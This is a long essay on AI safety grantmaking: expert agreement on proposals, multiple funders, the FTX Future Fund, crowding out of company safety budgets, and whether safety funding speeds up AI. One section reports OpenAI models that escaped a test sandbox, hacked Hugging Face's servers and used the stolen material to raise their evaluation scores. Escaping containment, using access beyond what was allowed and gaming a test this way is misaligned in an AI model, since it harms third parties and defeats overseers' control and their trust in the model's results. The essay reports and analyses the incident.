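Before the discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and estimated agreement on those at 77%, but these are the clearest cases, where a funder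 needs the least help.

The researchers had little time or information to judge each proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each one. Grantmakers spend longer, can ask questions and know who would do the work. The study also measured whether the researchers agreed with each other, but they could all agree and still be wrong.

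Together, these studies suggest that experts can weed out weak proposals but cannot reliably rank the strong ones. If so, another week spent evaluating a proposal that already looks strong is mostly wasted, and would be better spent checking whether a project could backfire.

AI models can't yet replace human judges. On the 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift the probability a model gave to its choice by up to 25 percentage points.

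### When any of ten funders can say yes

More funders would mean more people to read proposals, but also more chances for somebody to make a mistake that the others had avoided. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. In one of their examples, several scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air, and each has to decide whether to publish. If each publishes whenever publication seems to do more good than harm, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. The more scientists there are, the more likely at least one of them has badly misjudged the risk.

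The same applies to grants. If a project is harmful and each of ten independent funders has a 5% chance of wrongly backing it, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the project gets funded about 40% of the time. Now suppose each funder also has a 50% chance of backing any given good project.

| Funders | Chance a good project gets money | Chance a harmful project gets money |
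|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 10, if two must agree | 99% | 9% |

Most of the benefit of adding funders comes from the first few. Going from one funder to five nearly doubles a good project's chance of being funded, while going from five to ten adds about three percentage points to that chance and 17 to a harmful project's. Requiring two of the ten to agree cuts the harmful project's chance to 9% and barely lowers the good project's. Giving every funder a veto would be much too strict, because a good project would have to convince all ten.

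Real funders talk to each other and read the same papers, so their decisions are not independent, and the true figure for ten funders is probably below 40%. But a project that one funder rejected for a good reason can apply to another who may not know the reason, as 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers. The curse also matters only for harmful projects, since a useless study backed by one funder in ten wastes only that funder's money.

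In AI safety, the danger of having too few funders has been more obvious. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024. When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and work on whether AI systems could be conscious, groups there had few other funders to turn to. Good Ventures also can't pay for political campaigns, because it is a private foundation. Donors with different views can support work that one dominant funder misjudges or can't fund, and this is worth some extra risk as long as they consult each other about the dangerous cases.

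### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund tried to give away money faster than a small staff could evaluate grants. It launched in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

An open call for proposals led to 69 of the fund's grants, worth about $26 million. The fund had also given more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets from which they could recommend grants. They accounted for 168 grants, but only about $31 million. The fund's own small staff made the other 25 grants, worth about $73 million. Regranting therefore greatly increased the number of projects funded, but most of the money still depended on a few people's judgement.

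On 10 November the staff resigned, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects, counting on this money, and now had to compete for the funding that remained. FTX's bankruptcy estate also sought to recover money that grantees had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay back about $27 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

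None of this shows that the fast grants were bad. Fraud at the exchange brought down the fund, and nine months was too short to see what most of the projects would achieve. Grantees were harmed because they relied on a single donor whose money could suddenly disappear. A year's funding paid in advance by a donor with safer assets would have protected them, but a slower review of their proposals would not have.

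### Ways to judge more with the same people

Regranting suits small grants. The average regrant at the Future Fund was about $185,000, too little to justify weeks of a senior grantmaker's time. People working in a field often know of a promising student or a group that is about to run out of money. But they may also favour their friends, and giving a hundred people separate budgets creates the situation that Bostrom and colleagues warn about. A short check by a second person, who looks only for conflicts of interest and possible harm, deals with most of these problems and leaves the regrantor free to make odd choices.

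A funder could also increase the number of grantmakers. One commenter under Muehlhauser's post proposed having people start by awarding very small grants, or by working part-time, and giving bigger budgets to those who did well. The funder would learn more about candidates this way than from job applications. But AI safety grants can take years to show results, so at first the funder would have to judge candidates by their reasoning.

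Staged grants let a funder delay its hardest decision until it has more evidence. Suppose the funder in the earlier example reviews all 1,000 proposals hastily and gives the 340 that pass a small first grant. When that money runs out, it carefully reviews those 340 for large grants. If the errors in the two reviews are independent, the second review passes 112 of the 140 good projects and 20 of the 200 bad ones. About 85% of the large grants then go to good projects. This is a higher share than careful review of all 1,000 proposals would have achieved, and it takes about a third as many careful reviews.

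Something like this happened with MATS. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to what was then a side project of some people connected to a Stanford student group. The first cohort had five fellows, and hardly anyone could have predicted from a proposal what the programme would become. The method works less well when a project needs a large sum from the start, or when a few months of work reveal little. It also adds to the pressure on researchers to produce presentable results quickly, before the next review.

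Prizes let a funder judge finished work instead of a plan. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ideas on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when a false answer would look better to its users. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, mostly in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The contest was cheap and let unknown people prove themselves, but experts still had to read every entry, and the problem remained unsolved. Prizes also exclude people who can't afford to work for months without knowing whether they will be paid. They work best when a computer can score the results, but AI agents are already taking over much of that kind of work.

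If funders published their reviews, each one wouldn't have to evaluate every applicant from scratch. At present, even applicants learn little about how they were judged. The head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that ran out of money in 2025, complained that none of the big funders that turned it down had said how they weighed its strengths and weaknesses. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, score proposals from −5 to +5, and at one point a proposal needed an average of 2.9 to be funded, but applicants can't learn from a single number what to fix.

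He had previously run grant rounds for homelessness services, in which applicants knew in advance how points were awarded, such as up to eight for providing all the flats they had promised. He had an obvious interest in the matter. AI safety also has few results as easy to count as flats, and applicants would learn to write for the points. But a funder that wrote down its reasons before each decision could check years later which of those reasons had predicted results. AI safety funders have published very few such records.

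Candid reviews are hard to publish in full, because a referee who knows the applicant will read the comments may not mention, for example, that the applicant treated their last team badly. Funders could instead publish their reasons for most grants and share the sensitive parts privately with each other. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund knew what Muehlhauser knew about some of its applicants, it might fund fewer of them, or it might have good reasons to disagree with him.

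## Donations that replace what others would have spent

Sometimes a grant pays for a project that a company, government or other donor would otherwise have funded, and that funder spends the money on something else. Economists call this crowding out. If the grant fully replaces the other funding, it adds nothing to the project, however good the work is. Donors can avoid this by sharing information with each other.

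How much this matters depends on how the original funder spends the money it saves. If a new donor pays for a fellowship that Coefficient Giving would have renewed, Coefficient Giving can fund the next proposal on its list, which it would probably consider nearly as good. A government might spend the money on something unrelated to AI safety, such as roads. An AI company might spend it on making its models more powerful, in which case the donation could do harm.

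### How a company sets its safety budget

In September 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum set out a simple model of how donations replace what others would have spent. In this model, AI companies benefit from safety research because it improves their reputation and prevents accidents that lead to lawsuits or regulation. The first dollars they spend on it earn the most, so a company that cares only about profit adds to its safety budget until another dollar would earn no more there than in capabilities research.

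Suppose a company funds safety work until another dollar would earn more in capabilities, and it reaches that point at $100 million a year (an invented figure). Donors then give a nonprofit $30 million for work that the company finds exactly as useful as its own. If the company kept its safety budget at $100 million, the last $30 million would now earn less than it could in capabilities, so the company cuts the budget to $70 million and moves the rest. Total safety spending is still $100 million. Donors would have to pay for all of it before further donations increased the total.

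In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) makes a similar assumption in a more formal model, which covers everyday failures but not catastrophes. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. Both the agency and the developer of the underlying language model can pay for extra safety training, and their contributions add up. An agency that wants a certain total will therefore buy less when the developer has bought more.

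Donations completely replace a company's own safety spending only if the company knows about the outside work they fund, trusts it and can use it on its own systems. The company must also have been spending what its own interests justified.

According to the forum post, crowding out has not been a large problem so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to work on the most serious risks. The risk of crowding out therefore does little to justify a funder's restraint in 2016 or 2020, when companies were spending little that a donor could have replaced, but it is a better reason for caution in 2026.

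### Sixty cents on the dollar

Donations are more likely to replace part of what companies would have spent on safety research than all of it. If donors give $10 million and companies cut their own spending by 60 cents for each dollar donated, total spending on safety research grows by $4 million, so each additional dollar of research costs donors $2.50.

The other $6 million may go to capabilities. In the last column of the table, a value of 1 means that a dollar spent on capabilities does as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good.

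| Withdrawn per dollar given | Safety research added by $10 million | Cost of each added dollar | Harm per capabilities dollar above which the grant backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $1.00 | It never does |
| 20 cents | $8 million | $1.25 | 4 |
| 60 cents | $4 million | $2.50 | 0.67 |
| 90 cents | $1 million | $10.00 | 0.11 |
| $1 | Nothing | No research added | 0 |

AI companies spend far more on capabilities than on safety, so another $6 million would probably speed up capabilities work very little. The forum post's author also considers this harm small for the same reason. Crowding out is therefore much more likely to waste a donation than to make it harmful, unless the replacement is nearly complete.

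Published research makes it harder to calculate how much spending a donation replaces, because several companies can use the same work. Suppose three companies would each have spent $5 million building the same monitoring tool. A nonprofit that spends $10 million on a free version saves them $15 million. But if the tool would cost any one company $10 million to build and is worth only $5 million to each, none of them will build it alone, even though it is worth $15 million to them together. A grant for the tool would then not replace any company's spending.

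*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies will probably do too little exploratory safety research because the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Public grants therefore remain essential, according to the paper.

Companies might also spend part of any money freed up on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most things people can. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on how many firms are racing. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when few firms are racing, extra resources may give them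 room to pursue both speed and safety.

Faster progress on safety may also make it easier for companies to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, where the leader can pause until safety research catches up. In the model, faster safety progress favours such pauses, but a race remains possible even when safety advances at close to the maximum speed of AI development. These are theoretical results, and nobody has measured what an AI company does with the money it saves when a nonprofit does some of its safety work.

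### Evidence from research subsidies

Governments have long paid companies to do research, so economists have measured a similar effect in other industries. If crowding out were complete, a company that received $1 million would cut its own research spending by $1 million.

In *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022) pooled 347 estimates from 25 studies of subsidies and 251 estimates from 12 studies of tax credits. Each estimate measured how public support affected what companies spent on research from their own funds. Only 8.4% of the subsidy estimates showed companies significantly cutting that spending. After correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results, Dimos and colleagues found that an extra dollar of public support led companies to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money, so total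 research spending grew by slightly more than the government paid.

Dimos and Pugh's earlier review of 52 studies, *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, also rejected crowding out but found no substantial extra private spending. Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini found the same among manufacturers in the largest EU countries between 2007 and 2009, when companies short of cash had a strong reason to let a grant replace their own money.

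None of this supports a figure like 60 cents on the dollar, but AI safety differs in ways that could make replacement more common. An agency that subsidises a company can make the money conditional on a project the company would not have done alone. A donor who pays a nonprofit has no such control over an AI company's budget. In the 2022 review, subsidies also worked better for manufacturers, but not for high-tech firms.

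Research that governments carry out themselves is a closer parallel, because the money goes to an outside laboratory. *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D*, a literature survey, concludes that such research generally stimulates private research. The NIH windfalls that Azoulay and colleagues studied also led to more patents by private companies. Similarly, a nonprofit that discovers a new kind of failure in AI models may lead companies to spend more on fixing it. But companies usually build on public research because they expect to profit, and preventing a rare catastrophe may be less profitable than developing a drug.

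Donations seem to replace other funding more often when several funders support the same researchers, as Jacob and Lefgren concluded about NIH applicants. A safety researcher turned down by one donor may also find another donor or a job at an AI company.

### The Hugging Face incident

The second half of the forum post's model is about how companies and governments react when AI systems visibly fail. Its main example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

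*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI meant to isolate the models, leaving them only an internal service from which they could download software it had vetted. That service had a security flaw that nobody knew about. By exploiting it, the models got into more of OpenAI's network and, from there, onto the internet. Hugging Face seemed likely to have material about the test, so the models hacked into the company's servers and used what they found there to raise their scores.

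Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models.

OpenAI's safety effort then grew. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. In September it committed $1 billion to helping essential services defend against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That is about as much as Good Ventures expected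 to give in AI grants all year, although defending hospitals or power companies is a different task from making AI models safe.

Another cause was that OpenAI had test results in August suggesting that an unreleased model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Sizov (2026), writing for a Ukrainian news site, reports that OpenAI's representatives denied that the August measures were a direct response to the breach. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

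### When fewer failures mean less concern

According to the forum post, events like this regulate safety effort much as a thermostat regulates heat. Visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. That effort reduces failures, so concern fades and effort declines until something else goes wrong.

If so, a donor who pays for work that prevents visible failures is like someone who puts a small heater in a room with a thermostat. The boiler runs less and the room gets no warmer. The author infers that such work may achieve little in the long run because the failures it prevents would have prompted a similar effort, even if no company would have done that particular project. The author adds that the work might do slight harm if it prevents a contained failure that would have pushed governments towards a treaty.

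This inference is much weaker than the point about company budgets. Preventing a failure spares its victims, which is worth something even if concern later fades. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Concern also responds only to failures that people can see and survive, so an AI system that behaved well whenever anyone was watching would cause no alarm until it was too late.

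Alarm doesn't reliably produce good policy either, so anyone who counts on failures to bring about better rules is accepting certain harm for a benefit that may not come. California and New York require large AI companies to report safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz objects that a proposed federal law would permanently override state rules without requiring companies to keep catastrophic risk below any set level. Lawfare argues that OpenAI turned the crisis to its own advantage.

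Companies may also respond too slowly for the model to hold. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret that AI developers had long expected such an incident. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from test environments before and that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default. The company patched the earlier escapes but made the large changes only after a public breach. Outside work that prevented failures during such a delay would not have replaced anything.

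One possible explanation for why OpenAI did not monitor those tests is that it saw too little profit in it, perhaps because others would bear much of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on third parties. This is consistent with the model of company budgets, because a company that would spend $20 million instead of $100 million can still withdraw that $20 million when donors pay for the same work. But it can't withdraw more than that, so donors would start adding to total spending much sooner.

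The other explanation is that OpenAI misjudged its own interests, in which case the model's central assumption fails. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives another reason to doubt that assumption. Companies often adopt safety measures because regulators, employees or the public demand them, and choose measures that satisfy those groups. A better method from a nonprofit might then have little effect on what the company spends.

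Concern at OpenAI has not yet faded as predicted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its models in most uses, including every internal use that involved tools. But four months is a short time, and a year without a serious incident would be a better test.

Some safety work also makes failures easier to see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked over a weekend, and better monitoring might have revealed the attack sooner. Outside investigators can explain what went wrong, and independent tests can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. By the author's reasoning, this work should make people more concerned, at least when its results become public.

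### Work that companies won't pay for

Donations are least likely to crowd out a company's spending on work it has no commercial reason to fund. An AI company gains little from proving that its own product is dangerous, so donations for independent evaluations that it can't veto are unlikely to replace its spending. The same is true of donations for research into how countries could check that others were keeping an AI treaty. Donations for basic research that might be useful only for much more advanced systems are also fairly unlikely to replace company spending, because a company racing to release its next model has more urgent uses for its money.

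The forum post is most sceptical of funding work that an AI company could produce within a couple of months anyway. Training current models to stop flattering users is a likely example, since customers notice the problem. A grant might still bring the result forward, but getting it a few months sooner is worth far less than getting a result that would not otherwise exist.

A project's place on this scale can change. Before the Hugging Face incident, a company might have seen little commercial value in research on containing AI agents, but now it has reasons to pay for it. A donor could ask safety staff at several companies what they plan to do in the next year, although the staff may not be free to answer.

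Companies tend to fund projects whose results can be measured soon, and they neglect many of the projects that experts struggle to judge. A grantmaker that moves away from work others would have paid for may therefore make more mistakes.

### When companies lobby back

Policy advocacy mostly avoids this kind of crowding out, because AI companies are unlikely to pay for campaigns to restrict them. But the companies can respond by spending more on lobbying, which could cancel the effect of a donor's money.

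Suppose influence depended only on each side's share of total spending, and advocates spent $10 million against the companies' $90 million. Advocates would have 10% of the influence. If they doubled their budget and the companies did nothing, their share would rise to about 18%. AI companies can afford to push it back to 10%, but they would have to spend another $90 million, or nine dollars for each additional dollar from donors.

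The forum post gives other reasons to think that companies could not simply cancel the gains. People distrust technology companies, and lobbying presumably has diminishing returns too. Advocates who have a plan ready before a serious incident may also find politicians much more willing to listen afterwards. The post also predicts that advocates will benefit from having the truth on their side, but this argument is weaker when lawmakers can't easily tell which side is right.

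The history of New York's AI safety law gives some support to the worry. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. By his account, the governor signed a weaker version after lobbying from OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z.

Bores had an interest in defending his bill, but his account suggests that lobbying can undo much of what advocates win. Companies have reason to fight a costly bill whoever supports it, so his account doesn't show that donations to advocates provoked the lobbying. If the companies would have lobbied just as hard anyway, a larger advocacy budget would not have increased the opposition.

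## Safety money that speeds up AI

A donor's money achieves nothing when AI companies outspend their critics on lobbying. It could do more harm than good if it helps those companies build more powerful AI sooner, because that leaves everyone working on safety less time.

Besides freeing up company budgets, safety funding can speed up AI in four ways. A donor can give money to an AI developer. Researchers can find something that makes AI both safer and more useful. People who enter the field through a fellowship can take jobs building AI. And staff at a group funded by safety donors can leave to start a company that sells to AI developers.

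### Weighing days against safety

Suppose a grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe by S and brings dangerous AI forward by D days, both compared with a world in which the donor kept the money. If each day of preparation would have lowered the chance by v, the grant does net good when

S > D × v

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten years of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Each day of preparation would then lower it by about 0.003 points on average, so a grant that shortened the preparation by a week would have to lower the chance by about 0.02 points to make up for it.

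The harm and the benefit of a grant both depend on what would have happened without it. If another company would have found the same training method six months later, the grant sped up AI by six months at most, and it brought forward any safety benefit of the method by no more than that.

Grant money is now too small to speed up AI much by itself. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. Good Ventures' AI grants for the year total about $1 billion, or roughly 0.14% of that. Even if all of that grant money went into AI development, and progress were proportional to spending, a year of grants would bring AI forward by about half a day. With the invented numbers above, the grants would need to lower the risk by only about one in 74,000 to compensate for that speedup.

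But that calculation treats a dollar of grants like a dollar of computer chips, and an idea can be worth far more than it cost. Once somebody publishes a better training method, every company can use it on all its equipment. A method that made $740 billion of equipment 1% more productive would be worth $7.4 billion, even if a few people had developed it on a $1 million grant. A founding team can have a similar effect, since a new company can raise billions from investors and push its rivals to hurry. A handful of grants could therefore account for nearly all the harm.

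### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who would join one other director in overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and relatively little from OpenAI's use of the money. It thought OpenAI could become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and wanted to be close to one of the few organisations at the front of the field. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and push for work on alignment, meaning research on making AI do what its developers intend. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house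 with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised it, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The announcement did not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI, and early criticism focused on other issues. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, namely the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

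Someone who later reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would never have got going without the grant. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. OpenAI was already looking for more funders by early 2018 to pay for staff and computing.

Another commenter objected that this kind of research depends partly on luck. They compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and one ball in a hundred wins. If OpenAI could afford 100 draws anyway, 30 more would raise its chance of winning from 63% to 73%. If it could afford 1,000, the extra draws would make almost no difference. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion, but it collected only a fraction of that, so the grant may have mattered more than its defenders think.

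The endorsement that Hoffman worried about could have mattered more than the money. One defender of the grant, who thinks it was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy ever made, estimates that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. This defender doesn't think most of them were there because of the grant. But if the grant accounted for even 1% of their effect, it brought powerful AI forward by two to eleven days.

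The benefits of this spending are hard to assess. The same defender credits the board seat with making OpenAI take alignment more seriously. A commenter recalled hearing from a member of Open Philanthropy's staff that the seat had led to good changes, which confidentiality agreements kept secret. One public result may be OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. However, the computing used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the promised amount would be tiny by comparison by 2027.

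When an interviewer asked Karnofsky about the grant, he agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than another company in its place would have been.

Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board with his support. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat. Open Philanthropy had justified its grant to OpenAI by the influence it would bring, but little of that influence seems to have survived. The grant therefore looks poor in hindsight, though it could have had a large effect on decisions made before 2023 without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

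### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, as did Moskovitz. These were investments rather than grants, but they raise the same question of whether people who fear AI should help build it.

Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have raised as much from other investors, perhaps on better terms. His shares are also worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks the world will most need his donations.

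Tallinn accepts that investing in Anthropic also signalled approval, and says this gave him pause. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, declined to invest partly for this reason and partly because owning shares might have biased his thinking. Tallinn grants that having "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic with early recruiting. Still, he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest.

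For years, he could not spend much of his gains because they were in shares he could not easily sell. He admits that the policy would not work well if powerful AI came very soon. Such an investment does its harm early, while the donations come later, or not at all if the company fails. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should make its early investors' shares much easier to sell, so the donations may now arrive.

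A critic asked Tallinn whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition between AI companies. He answered that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning it is often impossible to tell whether an effect is good or bad. He said the problem comes up repeatedly when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators debate grants.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any work aimed at the distant future could have more than a 60–70% chance of turning out well. If failures did as much harm as successes did good, 100 grants with a 65% chance of success would do as much net good as 30 successes, so they would still be worth making. But grants often share the same assumptions, so many of them can fail together, and one very bad grant can outweigh dozens of good ones.

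### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The longest dispute over research that helps both safety and capabilities is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This makes a chatbot more helpful, less offensive and easier to sell.

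In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had never expected RLHF to be enough for very advanced AI, because people struggle to judge the consequences of what a model does, and a model might behave well until it could do serious damage. But he thought researchers would learn more about these problems by building a basic method and studying how it failed. More ambitious ideas, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need many of the same techniques.

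Christiano guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that he was among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, though not in the top ten. He also thought that bringing the excitement over ChatGPT forward by a week did little harm, because the lost week would have come from the quiet years around 2018, when few people were working on the risks. The busier years after ChatGPT would have lasted just as long.

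Habryka thought this was far too low. He guessed that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

The gap narrowed as they argued. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that figure, and thought a lasting increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka expected the money to do three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment because more of it would go directly towards AGI. That would make the loss 3–10 weeks. At the invented value of a day used earlier, losing ten weeks would cancel out a one-in-500 reduction in the risk of catastrophe. A reduction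 that large is a lot to expect from one line of research, but not obviously too much to expect from a method that other safety research has built on.

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and how much of the effect was due to RLHF depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Christiano thought that a free, convenient chatbot trained on examples of good conversations would have caused nearly as much excitement. He also noted that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and he expected Schulman would have come up with RLHF or something just as good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might not have done the work if someone had warned him that it would help commercialise AI.

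The closest thing to a test of the question is a comparison of two models that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained one partly on answers that human reviewers had rated highly and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF made a real but modest difference. But OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

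Habryka found stronger support in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became hostile to its users. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best alternative to RLHF, and concluded that a chatbot would not have been commercially viable without RLHF. That would be good evidence if he was right about the training, but he was relying on an outsider's guess.

Another critic argued that RLHF research could not have done good. If others would have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers made no difference, and if not, they did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but he has to measure the harm and the benefits against the same counterfactual.

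RLHF may be an unusual case. A researcher who assessed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund thought that when people from the AI safety community advanced capabilities, they were nearly always trying to. The only exception the researcher could think of was applied work on RLHF. The researcher also guessed that research is about ten times as effective at its intended purpose as at anything it helps by accident. On that guess, 1,000 safety researchers would speed up AI about as much as 100 capabilities researchers.

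Safety research can also speed up the release of AI without making it more capable. A company can't sell a household robot that occasionally kills a baby, so it must fix that fault first. Fixing faults that appear in everyday use makes everyone safer if the most dangerous faults become rarer too. But a much more capable system might fail in a way that earlier systems never did. In that case, fixing the everyday faults would mostly help the company release the system sooner. This gives donors another reason to prefer research on problems that don't hurt sales.

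### Fellows who join AI companies

In one analysis of MATS alumni, 49% were working on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Someone at MATS later reported a less favourable ratio of eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities.

With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the programme does net harm only if a typical capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The person at MATS thought one new safety researcher might make up for 100 new capabilities researchers, since far fewer people work on safety.

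A defender of field-building gave an example with made-up numbers. If 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, adding 500 to each group increases safety staff by 50% and capabilities staff by 5%. The ratio of safety to capabilities staff improves from 1:10 to 1:7. But AI would still arrive sooner, so the world is safer only if the extra safety research is worth more than the lost time.

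These figures also count everyone in a safety job as working on safety, though some may spend much of their time making a company's current products more reliable. That work may be valuable, but it can also help the company sell more and grow faster.

Reducing safety funding would not necessarily keep people out of AI companies. The researcher who assessed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund knew people who were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to AI safety and could find little else. The researcher thought a grant would have made joining an AI company less likely for a good share of the people the fund wanted to support but couldn't afford to.

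### The origins of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

A more serious charge is that the AI safety movement helped create the leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were already concerned about safety when they founded DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became their first funder. OpenAI made building safe AI part of its mission. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI, went on to lead Anthropic.

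Field-building money paid for only some of this, and much of the early movement's work was writing and conversation. But donors now pay for far more field-building than before, so the companies' origins matter to them. Bergal (2026) reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the Coefficient Giving team that funds this work gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal, who works on the team, thinks the work is still underrated. In a 2023 survey of 329 people, 60% named something the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers.

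The survey suggests that field-building can change what people do with their lives, though the sample was not random and the team's own grantees helped find some of the respondents. It also surveyed people who were working to prevent catastrophes or seemed likely to do so, so it would probably have missed anyone whom a fellowship had inspired to build more powerful AI. Bergal acknowledges that field-building can do harm, for instance by giving power to people who make the field worse, but believes the benefits have been substantially larger.

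In a 2026 exchange, one participant argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of field-building, then field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far. Habryka thought this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it for a community that has publicly worried about AI for many years, and that people now turn to when they want to understand AI.

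A defender of field-building doubted that the movement had sped up AI enough to matter much. They argued that without the movement, the world would have faced the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare usefully. They also expected future field-building to speed up AI much less than it had in the past, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from outside the movement.

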